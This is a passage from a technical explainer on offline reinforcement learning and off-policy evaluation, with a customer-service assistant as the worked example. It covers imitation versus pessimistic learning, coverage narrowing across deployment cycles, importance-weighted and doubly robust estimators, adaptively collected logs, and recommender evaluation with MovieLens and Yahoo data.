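Imitation is cheap and stable, so the other methods have to justify their extra trouble. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare worst-case bounds on how far each approach falls short of the best policy. They assume that the total return is at most 1, as when a task simply succeeds or fails. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

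- imitation: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- pessimistic reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

S is the number of states, H the effective number of steps and N the number of logged decisions. C is the coverage ratio described earlier, with the best policy as the target, so C equals 1 if the best policy produced the log.

With 100 states, 20 steps and 100,000 logged decisions, the bound is 0.02 for imitation and 0.16 for pessimistic learning when C is 1. When C is 1.1, the bound for imitation rises to 1.02, which guarantees nothing, and the bound for pessimistic learning rises only to 0.17. Ten times as much data would cut the pessimistic bound to 0.05 but leave the imitation bound just above 1, because imitation copies the log's mistakes however many examples it has. These figures leave out constants, so they show only how the bounds change with C and the amount of data, and an actual policy may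 do much better than its bound.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that if the log comes from an expert and the problem has no special structure, no offline method can improve on imitation's worst case by more than logarithmic factors. Reinforcement learning can still outperform imitation on expert data if only a few states require exactly the right action. It can also do better with noisy data than imitation does with expert data, especially on long tasks. Their experiments with mazes, robot arms and Atari games supported these conclusions, though the reinforcement learning methods needed careful tuning.

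The pricing simulation favoured imitation because the logged prices were close to the best ones. Even when the logging policy chose 90% of its prices at random, imitation earned at least 95% of the optimum, because the most common price in each situation was still a good one. The assistant's log is worse to imitate because its most common opening, answering at once, is the less successful of the two. Imitation would therefore keep the success rate at about 51%.

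### Paying people to watch adverts

ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, has tested several of these methods on live traffic. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers users a small bonus for watching an advert. The system has to choose the bonus before the advertiser's payment is known. Users may decline if the bonus is too low, but one that is too high may cost more than the advert earns. A generous offer may also make the user expect more next time.

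The reward is the advertising revenue minus a multiple of any bonus paid. From the log, the team trained a model to predict whether the user would accept, whether they would finish the advert, how much revenue it would bring and how the user's state would change. The policy then learned from a mixture of real and simulated steps. In its simplest form, the training loss was

value error + β[average Q of proposed actions − average Q of logged actions],

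where β sets the strength of the pessimism. Training also penalised the squared difference between the policy's bonus and the logged one.

The model simulated only one step ahead. When it predicted revenue from the information available to the live policy, its total absolute error was 84% of actual revenue for one step and 141% when it relied on its own earlier predictions. For one-step simulations, Zhao and colleagues could add details of each real request, which cut the error to 39%.

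Four live tests ran in succession, with more than ten million devices in each group. The cost per user did not differ significantly between the groups in any test.

| Policy in use | Challenger | Change in net profit per user |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model that treats each offer separately | Q-learning variant with imitation | +7.7% |
| Q-learning variant with imitation | Implicit Q-learning | −0.9% (not significant) |
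| Q-learning variant with imitation | Implicit Q-learning with the user model | +8.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with the user model | Implicit Q-learning alone, retrained | −6.6% |

In the last test, better data did not substitute for the better method. Zhao and colleagues trained the challenger on newer logs, which the more profitable policy had produced, but the gain still disappeared. The challenger got users to watch 24% more adverts but brought in 5% less revenue, apparently because it gave more of the bonuses to users whose views were worth less.

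The live tests added or removed the user model and its pessimistic penalty together. In offline estimates, removing only the penalty lowered the profit of one model-based policy from 20.9% above the baseline to 2.3% below, and that of another from 20.8% above to 3.5% above. Adding the penalty to methods without a user model slightly reduced their estimated profit, probably because they already stayed close to the log. None of the live tests found a significant change in longer-term user activity, although the system optimises only short-term profit.

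### How coverage narrows over several cycles

Pessimism helps keep the next release from choosing actions that the log has too little data to evaluate, but it can also reject good actions that nobody tried. In an example from the economics survey, an operator can keep or replace an engine. The log contained no replacements at high mileage, where replacing was the best choice. CQL estimated the value of replacing there at −2.78, when the true value was 4.31, and ordinary Q-learning left the estimate at zero. Both policies kept the old engine, so if the operator deployed either one, the next log would contain no high-mileage replacements either.

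An action that does appear in the log can disappear over several deployment cycles. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 cases per cycle. Asking first always solves 60% of cases and answering at once solves 50%. After each cycle, the team subtracts two standard errors from each success rate, never going below zero, and updates the policy with the exponential formula above, using α = 0.1 and only the latest log. The number of cases in which the assistant asks first depends heavily on where it starts:

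| Cycle | Starting from 20 cases | Starting from 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 137 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 207 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 339 |

With 100 cases, the pessimistic value of asking first is 0.50, higher than the 0.47 for answering at once. With 20 cases it is only 0.38, so the assistant asks less often. The next log then contains fewer cases of asking, which increases the penalty and makes asking even less likely. By the fourth cycle, the assistant asks first in about one in 100,000 cases, although its success rate when it asks has not changed.

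Training on all past logs would slow the decline to about 20, 8.5, 4.6 and 2.7 cases per cycle. But the total would level off at around 40, too few for asking first to overtake. Real success rates would also vary by chance, so the policy would sometimes keep using an action that started with 20 cases.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that a model trained on a narrower log predicts poorly outside that log's range. Their log included bonuses that varied by up to 50% in either direction. They trained a separate prediction model only on cases in which the variation stayed within 20%. Its revenue error was 30% of actual revenue on cases within that range, but 99% on cases outside it. A team that narrows the range of bonuses in one cycle may therefore be unable to judge a wider range in the next.

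A team can limit this narrowing by choosing actions at random for a while, as Facebook did for failed logins. After a failed attempt, the service can either ask for the password again or send a recovery code, which costs money. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Apostolopoulos, 2021) describes how the company trained a Q-learning policy on three weeks of random choices between the two. The reward was based on whether the user was active that day, minus the cost of the codes.

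In a month-long live test, the new policy had about 6% lower message costs than the previous supervised learning system, and user engagement was similar. Choosing at random reduced monthly engagement by 0.7% and raised message costs by about 4% compared with the new policy.

The company therefore deployed the new policy but had it choose at random in 10% of cases, so that each of the two actions had a probability of at least 5%. Two policies trained on the resulting logs performed about as well as the first, with no significant difference in engagement or cost. This was only one round of retraining, and 80% of login sequences had a single step, so the result doesn't show what would happen over many cycles or in long conversations.

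The same rule would help the assistant that started with 20 cases of asking first. It would ask first in at least 50 of the next 1,000 cases, bringing the total to at least 70. With 70 cases, pooling the two logs would give asking first a pessimistic value of 0.483, just above 0.477 for answering at once.

### Keeping uncertain options open

Ni and colleagues argue that adding random choices at deployment may not be enough, and that offline training should preserve options if the policy will keep learning. They want a policy that remembers what has happened, tries uncertain actions that might be good, and switches to others when those fail.

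Suppose a new style of answer solves 80% of problems for half of the assistant's customers and 20% for the other half, while the usual style solves 55% for everyone. The log doesn't record which customers are in which half. The new style averages only 50%, so a policy that must commit to one style should choose the usual one, which would solve an average of 5.5 problems over ten conversations with the same customer. A policy that tries the new style in the first conversation, keeps it if it works and otherwise switches back would solve about 6.0. Training that scores each style by its worst case would never produce that policy, because it would reject the new style for solving only 20% of problems in its worst case.

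One way to train such a policy is *Bayesian offline reinforcement learning*. The program keeps a range of environments that fit the log and maximises the policy's average return across them. It treats an unlogged action as uncertain, whereas pessimism treats it as bad. While the policy is in use, each result changes how likely each of these environments is, so the policy can adapt without any change to its parameters.

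In *offline-to-online fine-tuning*, by contrast, the offline policy is trained further on live experience. Levine and colleagues describe a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts and then improved considerably with live practice. But fine-tuning may not bring back actions that offline training has almost eliminated. Ni and colleagues cite research suggesting that, in large language models, reinforcement learning often makes existing behaviours more or less likely without reliably finding new ones.

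The position paper by Ni and colleagues reports no new experiments, and its figure showing how a policy loses good actions as its range narrows is schematic, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. Most tests of adaptive policies have used simple bandit-like problems or modified versions of existing tasks, and benchmarks rarely measure whether an offline policy improves with use. Ni and colleagues also acknowledge that relaxing pessimism brings back the overestimates that pessimism was meant to prevent. They suggest simulating many steps ahead to control these overestimates, but this may be difficult in a system like ByteDance's, where the model's errors grew when it built on its own predictions.

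Conservatism is most justified when a single mistake can do serious harm. In the example of the two answering styles, trying the new style gains about half a solved problem per customer over ten conversations. If each use of it also carried a 1% chance of a mistake as bad as 100 unsolved problems, the first attempt alone would lose one solved problem on average, twice the gain. A hospital or lender may also be unable to reverse the harm before the policy has learned from it. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and mention methods that let the operator adjust it after training. A team could then let an assistant experiment with its wording while keeping it close to the log when it issues refunds.

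## Estimating a policy's value before it is deployed

A cautiously trained policy can still be worse than the one it replaces, so a team needs to estimate the new policy's value before customers deal with it. *Off-policy evaluation* makes this estimate from a log that a different policy produced. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this is easier than finding the best policy, because the log has to cover only what the target policy would do.

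The customer-service team wants to evaluate the policy that would open with a question 80% of the time, using its 1,000 logged cases, 10% of which opened that way. If the team trained the new policy on this log, it should have kept some cases back for the evaluation. Otherwise the policy will look better than it is, because training favours whatever happened to succeed in those cases.

### Estimators for a single decision

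The *direct method* relies on a reward model. For each logged situation s, the model predicts the reward r̂(s, a) of every action, and the estimate is

the average over the log of Σ p(a | s) r̂(s, a),

where p is the target policy and the sum is over actions. If the model simply uses the success rates in the log, 60% for asking first and 50% for answering at once, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. The method needs no propensities, and it produces a number even for actions the log never contains, which makes it easy to trust too much. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, note that accurate reward models are very hard to learn in practice. The typical error is therefore bias, and a larger log won't remove it if the model can't represent the true rewards.

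*Importance weighting* uses the real rewards. With the same weights w = p(a | s)/p₀(a | s) as in policy gradients, the estimate is

the average of w × r.

Logged questions again have a weight of 8 and immediate answers a weight of 0.222, so the 60 successes after a question count as 480 and the 450 after an immediate answer count as 100. Dividing the total by the 1,000 logged interactions gives an estimated success rate of 0.58 for the target policy. This estimate is unbiased if the propensities are right, if every action the target policy might take had some chance of being logged, and if nothing outside the log influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. The usual problem is high variance. Here the standard error is 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the logging policy's own success rate.

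Some of that variance comes from the number of questions the log happens to contain. If the assistant had by chance asked first in 110 cases instead of 100, with the same success rates, the estimate would have been 0.63. The *self-normalised* estimator prevents this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

Σwr / Σw.

With 110 questions, the estimator still gives 0.58. Its small bias disappears as the log grows, and its standard error is 3.9 points.

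The *effective sample size* expresses the remaining loss of precision:

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size for this log is 1,000²/6,444, or about 155, so the 1,000 logged cases are about as informative as 155 cases from running the target policy.

*Clipping* caps the weights. A cap of 4 halves the standard error of the basic importance-weighted estimate, but it also halves the weight of every success after a question, so the estimate falls to 0.34. Self-normalising the clipped weights brings it back up to 0.57, which is close to the correct value here only because the two openings have similar success rates.

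The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the log to correct it:

the average of Σ p(a | s) r̂(s, a) + w(r − r̂(s, a)).

Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts a 70% success rate for asking first. The direct method then gives 0.66. The model predicted 70 successes from the 100 logged questions, but there were only 60, so the correction is −10 × 8/1,000 = −0.08, which brings the estimate back to 0.58. Now suppose the model is right but the log wrongly gives the propensity of asking as 0.2. Importance weighting would give 0.35, while the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.58, because the model's errors average zero and the correction is therefore zero even with the wrong weights. The doubly robust estimator needs only the reward model or the propensities to be right, not both.

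If the propensities are right, even a crude reward model helps. Dudík and colleagues mention guessing 0.5 for every reward. For the assistant, this would cut the standard error from 5.9 points to 4.0.

| Estimator | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, using the log's success rates | 0.58 | 3.9 |
| Importance weighting | 0.58 | 5.9 |
| Self-normalised | 0.58 | 3.9 |
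| Clipped at 4 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Clipped at 4 and self-normalised | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| Doubly robust | 0.58 | 3.9 |

A standard error of 3.9 points gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 66%, which includes the logging policy's success rate of 51%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a narrow interval above the logging policy's value supports deployment and a wide one does not. The interval for the estimated improvement of 7 points runs from just below zero to 14. The new policy is probably better, but 1,000 cases with so few questions are not quite enough to establish it.

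All these estimates also assume that future customers will behave like the logged ones, which may stop being true once the new policy is in use.

### Sequences of decisions

Because weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, importance weighting quickly loses precision on long conversations. Suppose the assistant chooses between asking and answering ten times per conversation, with the same probabilities each time. The mean squared weight is

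0.1 × 8² + 0.9 × 0.222² = 6.44

for one decision and 6.44¹⁰, or about 120 million, for ten. Dividing the number of logged cases by this figure gives the approximate effective sample size. For one decision that is the 155 found above, but for ten decisions the team would need some 120 million logged conversations to match a single conversation with the target policy.

The two policies rarely produce similar conversations. More than 99% of the target policy's conversations would contain at least five questions, compared with about one in 600 of the logged ones. A log of 1,000 conversations would usually give an estimate far too low, because it would lack the rare conversations that should receive most of the weight. A smaller change in policy is much easier to evaluate. If the target policy asked 20% of the time instead of 80%, the mean squared weight after ten decisions would be only 2.9.

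*Per-decision weighting* leaves out the weights of decisions that came after a reward, since they can't have affected it:

the average of w₁r₁ + γw₁w₂r₂ + γ²w₁w₂w₃r₃ + …

A reward at the third step then has a mean squared weight of about 270. This doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, such as a record of whether the assistant solved the problem.

*Fitted Q evaluation* extends the direct method to sequences. It resembles Q-learning, but it moves Q(s, a) towards

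r + γ Σ p(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

so it averages over the target policy's next actions instead of taking the highest value. The estimate is the average of Σ p(a | s) Q(s, a) over the starting states. In the earlier example, order look-ups solve 60% of cases and unlogged refunds 30%, but the network expects 90% from refunds. If the target policy issues a refund 10% of the time in that state, fitted Q evaluation values the state at 0.63 instead of the true 0.57. If the policy always issues a refund, the error is as bad as in Q-learning. The method has low variance on long tasks, but it needs a class of functions that can represent the true values, and errors pass from each step to the ones before it.

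*Occupancy ratios* avoid the product of weights by comparing how often each policy reaches a given situation. At each step, the weight for a state and action is

d(s, a) / d₀(s, a),

where d is how often the target policy would produce that combination at that step and d₀ is how often the logging policy did. The estimate adds up the weighted average reward at each step. Suppose 70% of customers who get a question reply with an order number, and 20% of those who get an immediate answer also send one. The logging policy reaches this state in 25% of cases and the target policy would reach it in 60%, so the ratio is 2.4 for all these customers. Multiplying weights would instead give 8 to those who got a question and 0.222 to the rest. The mean squared weight on reaching the second step falls from 6.44 to 1.65.

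This saving depends on the state containing everything relevant. Customers irritated because the assistant made them look up an order number may behave differently from those who volunteered it, and the shared ratio will then be wrong. The ratios also have to be estimated from the log, which simple counting can do when there are few states. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) studies an estimator that counts how often each action led to each next state, uses those frequencies to estimate how likely the target policy is to be in each state at every step, and adds up the average rewards the policy would collect there.

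The doubly robust estimator also has a form for sequences. Starting at the end of each logged conversation and working backwards, it computes

Vₜ = Σ p(a | sₜ) Q(sₜ, a) + wₜ[rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

and averages V₁ over the log. A good Q makes the term in brackets small, so there is less for the weights to magnify. They still multiply from step to step, though, and over ten decisions like the assistant's they could overwhelm even a fairly accurate Q. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accepts some bias in exchange for a lower mean squared error, by blending importance-weighted estimates with those from a model of the environment.

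### When the logging policy was itself learning

The standard errors above assume that the logging policy stayed fixed, so that one case's outcome did not affect how the assistant handled the next. Many systems change their action probabilities as results come in. Pooling logs from several deployment cycles creates a similar problem, because each cycle's results determine the next cycle's policy.

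*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows what goes wrong with a two-stage trial of two equally good actions. Suppose the assistant ran such a trial on two openings that each solve 50% of cases. It would choose between them at random for the first 500 cases. In 90% of the next 500, it would use whichever opening had done better so far.

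The simple success rate for asking first is now biased downwards. If asking happens to succeed unusually often in the first half, the assistant asks many more times, and the later results bring the average back towards the true rate. If it happens to fail unusually often, the assistant seldom asks again, so the average stays too low. The bias is only about 0.4 percentage points here, but it grows when an algorithm adapts more aggressively. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, simulated an algorithm that learned which of five treatments suited each of five kinds of person. After 1,000 decisions, the direct method substantially underestimated the value of a policy that gave everyone the same treatment.

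Importance weighting removes this bias if each weight uses the propensity at the time of the decision. But its precision depends on chance results in the first half. If asking did well in the first half, its propensity in the second half is 0.9 and the standard error of its estimated success rate is about 2.3 percentage points. Otherwise, the propensity is 0.1 and the standard error is about 5.2 points. Over many repetitions, the errors follow a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one, whereas the usual confidence interval assumes a single bell curve.

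Calculating a separate standard error for each log does not always solve the problem. Bibaut and Kallus (2024) explain in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* that the total variance must not carry too much information about the outcomes. In the two-stage trial, a large standard error suggests that asking did badly in the first half, and those bad results are also part of the estimate.

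Adaptation matters little if the algorithm quickly settles on fixed probabilities and then runs for a long time. It may never settle if two actions are equally good, because which one it favours then depends on chance. Hadad and colleagues add that people often use adaptive experiments when they can collect only limited data, so they seldom collect many cases after the algorithm has settled.

The simplest remedy is to use only the latest batch, if the policy stayed fixed while the team collected it. This discards the older logs, which may contain most of the examples of some actions.

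*Adaptive weighting* keeps all the data. It computes a doubly robust score for each case, the quantity that the doubly robust estimator averages, and gives less weight to scores from periods when they were noisy:

Σ(h × score) / Σh.

To estimate the value of a single action with current propensity e, the weight h can be set to √e. The variance of each score is roughly proportional to 1/e, so the weighted scores all have about the same variance even when the algorithm changes its probabilities. In the two-stage trial, h would be 0.71 in the first half and either 0.95 or 0.32 in the second. The reward model for each case must also use only earlier cases. The usual practice of fitting it on one part of the data and applying it to the rest, regardless of order, assumes the cases are independent.

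For a target policy that mixes actions, Zhan and colleagues replace 1/e with

V = Σ p(a | s)² / e(a | s),

averaged over situations, and set h = 1/√V. For the assistant, V is 6.44 when it asks 10% of the time and 1.11 when it asks 90% of the time, so a case from the second period would count about 2.4 times as much. Setting h = 1/V usually reduces the error further, but Zhan and colleagues have no proof that the resulting confidence intervals are valid.

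In simulations by Hadad and colleagues with three actions and up to 100,000 decisions, adaptively weighted intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the worst action had only about 50 observations. Ordinary intervals around the simple average were much too narrow when the actions had similar values. But when the actions differed clearly, the simple average was often closer to the true value, so it may be the better choice for a team that wants a single estimate rather than an interval.

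Zhan and colleagues turned 86 classification datasets into bandit problems. On most of them, adaptive weighting had a smaller error than the ordinary doubly robust estimator, in many cases about half as large. Weights that also varied with the situation were more accurate still. But in a separate simulation where all actions were equally good, confidence intervals based on those weights fell short of the intended coverage, while intervals based on the simpler weights reached it.

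### What the theory guarantees for adaptive logs

The proofs behind these intervals require known propensities, rewards that don't drift over time, and continued exploration. The smallest propensity may fall almost as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far, if choices ignore the situation, but it must fall more slowly than 1/√t if they depend on it. Ignoring constant factors, those limits are 0.01% and 1% at the 10,000th decision. When choices depend on the situation, the algorithm's long-run probabilities must also be nearly the same each time it runs, which can fail when two actions are equally good for some customers. Bibaut and Kallus describe another weighting method that avoids this last condition but limits how complicated the algorithm's policies can be.

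Other fixes don't assume that the estimate is normally distributed. *Always-valid* intervals hold simultaneously at every point in the experiment, so they remain valid even if the team stops as soon as the results look good. They don't need propensities and work even for deterministic algorithms, but they tend to be wide and require a known bound on the rewards or their variance.

A team can also simulate the logging algorithm many times under each plausible combination of success rates and keep the combinations that could easily have produced the observed result. In steps of one percentage point, two openings give about 10,000 combinations to simulate, and five give about ten billion.

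Most of these results apply to very large logs. Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, prove an upper bound on the doubly robust estimator's mean squared error for a log of any size. The bound is the error the estimator would have with a perfect reward model, plus a term that weights the actual model's squared errors by the squared importance weights. The reward model should therefore be most accurate on actions that the target policy often chooses and the logging policy rarely took. Lee and Ma train the model by online learning, updating it after each case, and show that no method can do fundamentally better with a large log. Their result assumes known propensities and covers only single decisions.

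For sequences, Madhow and colleagues prove that the main part of their estimator's error is at most, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the sum over steps, states and actions of

(target policy's visits) × √(variance of the next state's value / logged visits).

An accurate estimate requires many records of a state if the target policy would often visit it and what happens next greatly affects the final result. The worst-case version of this error bound is √H times the best known bound for independent data, where H is the number of steps, or about 3.2 times for ten steps. A team can remove this extra factor by keeping the same number of records for every combination of step, state and action, but if the rarest combination has 50 records, the team must discard 4,950 of the 5,000 records for a common one. Madhow and colleagues conjecture that discarding data is unnecessary.

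They also prove that exploring well on average is not enough. For example, a system might toss a coin once to decide whether to try every action often or never try a certain one. It explores well on average, but half the time its log contains nothing about that action. The guarantees therefore require enough visits in the actual log, which the team can count.

Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021) prove in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* that if a logging system's exploration falls faster than 1/t, where t counts its decisions, no method can be sure of finding a nearly optimal policy, however long the log. An action chosen with probability 1/√t is tried about 2,000 times on average in a million decisions. With probability 1/t it is tried about 14 times, and with 1/t² fewer than two times, even if the system runs forever.

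### Evaluating an algorithm that will keep learning

Before deploying an assistant that keeps learning from its own results, a team needs to know how well the whole learning process would perform, including the mistakes the assistant makes along the way. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a team can't find this out by training the algorithm on 70% of a log and testing the result on the other 30%, because the algorithm would have made different choices when running live and so learned from different data.

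One solution is to replay the log as though it were live. *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020) applies this to data from an old A/B test. For each logged case, the algorithm picks an action. If this matches the logged action, the algorithm receives the reward and learns from it. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the case. This gives unbiased results if the cases are independent and the logging policy chose every action with equal probability. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents importance weighting as the alternative, which requires modifying the learning algorithm to use weighted rewards.

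If the logging probabilities were unequal, the evaluator can use *rejection sampling*, accepting each case with probability

w / M,

where M is the largest weight any action could have. Suppose the algorithm currently wants to ask first 80% of the time. M is 8, so the evaluator accepts every logged question but only about 2.8% of immediate answers. From the 1,000 cases it would accept 100 questions and about 25 immediate answers, which is the 80–20 mix the algorithm wanted. The weights change whenever the algorithm updates its policy.

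Mandel and colleagues extend this idea to sequences in three ways:

- The *queue* evaluator sorts the log into a separate queue for each state and action. When the algorithm takes an action, it gets the next result in that queue. This needs no propensities.
- *Per-state rejection sampling* keeps one stream of records per state and accepts or rejects each record as above. It uses more of the log when the algorithm and the logging policy choose similarly.
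- *Per-episode rejection sampling* accepts or rejects whole conversations. It doesn't require the state to capture everything relevant, but it accepts very few long conversations.

All three stop when they run out of suitable data. Until then, each result the algorithm receives has the same distribution it would have had live, given what has happened so far. But stopping can cause bias. If the logging policy took one action 99% of the time and the algorithm takes it half the time, simulated runs in which the algorithm takes the rare action will tend to end early, so the longest runs will over-represent the common action. A version of per-episode sampling that keeps M fixed removes this bias from the estimates it produces, but it often accepts hardly any conversations.

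These methods need a great deal of data. Mandel and colleagues used a log of 11,550 players of an educational game about fractions, with 11 possible actions at each step. With four steps per player and an algorithm that chose fairly randomly, per-episode sampling could simulate an average of 261 players before stopping, and per-state sampling could simulate 174. In a toy problem with 20 steps but only six states, the per-episode method did poorly and the other two methods did much better.

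Fitting a model of the environment to the log and running the algorithm in it would avoid this shortage. But in another toy problem, a model fitted to 100 records soon gave very poor estimates, which made the algorithm appear to learn much faster than it did. Per-state sampling stopped instead of giving such estimates.

A single replay can also mislead, because the algorithm may settle on a good or bad action by luck. Dudík and colleagues point out that the average reward in one run can differ from the algorithm's expected reward by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, however long the run lasts. Averaging several runs on separate parts of the log helps but uses up data faster. Their evaluator makes the log last longer by accepting more cases than strict rejection sampling allows. In the worst case, this adds a bias to the total reward over T decisions of

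[T(T + 1)/2] × ε/(1 − ε),

where ε measures how far the acceptance probabilities depart from the correct ones. With ε = 0.001 and 100 decisions, that is about five successes.

In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) return to simulation but account for the simulator's errors. They estimate each action's reward distribution from the log, run the learning algorithm thousands of times with simulated rewards, and average the results. They then calculate how much this average would change if each estimated distribution changed slightly, and use that to turn uncertainty about these distributions into a confidence interval for the algorithm's value.

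One test used a simulator built from a trial of payments for taking part in phone surveys in Uganda. The log had 250 random choices among three payment options, and the policy being evaluated was an algorithm that would learn over 250 decisions. The new intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, while those from standard methods did so much less often. But the theory covers only repeated choices among a few actions with no information about the situation. If the logging policy was itself adaptive, the intervals with a proven guarantee are about 1.4 times as wide for three unknown success rates at 95% confidence. Comparable guarantees do not yet exist for an assistant whose choices depend on the customer's message.

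### Checks before trusting an estimate

The team should first check coverage for each type of situation. Suppose 15% of messages concern billing and the old assistant never asked a question first in those cases. The overall 10% rate could hide this, but a table of message types and openings would show an empty cell. The average weight should also be close to 1, but here it would be about 0.88, because billing cases would all have a weight of 0.2. Chance could hardly explain that gap in a log of 10,000 cases, although it might in a log of 1,000. The team should also check the recorded propensities. Among cases with a recorded propensity of 0.10 for asking, the assistant should have asked in about 10%.

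The next step is to check the largest weights. The 100 logged questions carry 80% of the total weight, but none carries more than 0.8%. If one more question had a recorded propensity of 0.001, its weight would be 800, as much as the other 100 combined, and the estimate would depend largely on that one result. The team should check such cases individually, since a logging error may explain the low propensity.

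An effective sample size of 155 is enough for a rough comparison but too small to detect an improvement of two or three points. A high effective sample size does not guarantee that the log covers what the new policy would do. If the old assistant had never asked a question first, every case would have a weight of 0.2 and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000, even though the log contained no evidence about asking. The problem would show up in the average weight, which would be 0.2 rather than about 1.

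Comparing estimators is useful if they depend on different assumptions. If a direct estimate is 0.66 and a doubly robust one is 0.58, the reward model may overestimate the reward for questions, or the propensities may be wrong. Agreement means less when the methods use the same information. In the assistant's case, the direct and self-normalised estimates had to match because both come from the same two success rates. Comparing estimators cannot detect a fault in the log that affects all of them, such as unrecorded failures.

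The most demanding check is to estimate the value of a past policy whose live results the team already knows. Suppose an earlier version of the assistant asked first 30% of the time, and the team uses the current log to estimate its success rate at 53%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If that version actually solved 47% of a large number of cases, something is wrong with the log, the estimator or the assumption that customers have stayed the same. A match would be encouraging, but the earlier version's largest weight is 3 and the new policy's is 8, so the test is easier than the real task. If possible, the team should choose a past policy that differs from the logging policy about as much as the new one does.

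## How far off-policy estimates can be trusted when the system made its own data

Even with accurate propensities and unlimited data, an off-policy estimate can at best give a new policy q's value in M(b), the environment that the logging policy b created. If the organisation deploys q, it will receive q's value in M(q), the environment that q creates. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* calls this the performative value.

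The customer-service team's estimate of 0.58 assumes that asking first will still solve 60% of cases when the assistant does it 80% of the time instead of 10%. Suppose customers tire of so many questions, and asking then solves only 45% of cases. If answering at once still solves 50%, the new policy's success rate is

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.46,

which is worse than the old policy's 0.51.

With a million cases from the old assistant, the 95% confidence interval would run from 57.8% to 58.2%, but the estimate would still be 12 points too high. The team can still calculate how strong a reaction to the release would cancel the new policy's gain. If the success rate of asking fell by nine points, to about 51%, the new policy would do no better than the old one.

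*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the *direct* improvement, measured in the old environment, from the improvement after deployment. For the assistant these are +0.07 and −0.05, and the customers' reaction accounts for the difference of −0.12. Off-policy evaluation estimates only the direct improvement.

### Three different failures

An estimate can also be wrong about M(b) itself, either because the log contains too little evidence or because something distorts that evidence. The remedies differ:

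| Failure | How it could affect the assistant | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | The log has few questions, and perhaps none about billing | More random choices, grouping similar actions, choosing a policy closer to the log |
| Confounding | The old assistant mostly questioned patient customers, and the log doesn't record patience | Random choices with recorded propensities, or a record of whatever influenced the choice |
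| Reacting environment | Customers behave differently once most of them get a question | Deploying the new policy or a step towards it, or assuming how customers will react |

Random choices in the old log help with poor coverage and confounding, but they provide no evidence about how users would react to a policy that has never been used. Most published evidence concerns the first two problems.

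### Recommenders tested on their own logs

A deployed recommender largely determines which items people see and rate, so a new model can score well on the log by favouring the same items. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, give an example from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They tested two models, BPR and WMF, on about 200,000 ratings kept out of training. They scored each model from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking the films a user liked nearer the top.

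| Films in the test | Share of ratings | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 with the most ratings | 1% | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| The other 3,445 | 99% | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| All films | 100% | 0.373 | 0.369 |

WMF did better on 99% of the ratings, but BPR did better overall because of four films. In Simpson's paradox, a trend holds in every group and reverses in the total. This result differs slightly because WMF did better in one group and BPR in the other. The MovieLens data can't show which model users would prefer, since nobody rated films chosen at random.

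Two other datasets do include ratings of random items. About 5,400 users of Yahoo's music service each rated ten random songs, and 290 people in a simulated coat shop each rated 16 random coats. Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models by their scores on these random items, then checked how well several methods recovered that ranking from the ordinary ratings. Their own method scores each model separately on heavily exposed items and on the rest, then weights each score by its group's share of the ratings. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

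| Method applied to the ordinary ratings | τ, Yahoo | τ, coats |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.622 | 0.202 |
| Importance weighting with estimated propensities | 0.644 | 0.225 |
| Two groups scored separately | 0.710 | 0.283 |
| Heavily exposed items left out | 0.722 | 0.509 |

Scoring the groups separately raised τ by 14% for Yahoo and 40% for the coats. The difference between those percentages is misleading because τ started much lower for the coats. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs ranked in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. This share rose from 81% to 86% for Yahoo and from 60% to 64% for the coats, or about four more pairs in every hundred in both cases. Scoring the groups separately made no significant difference for some short recommendation lists.

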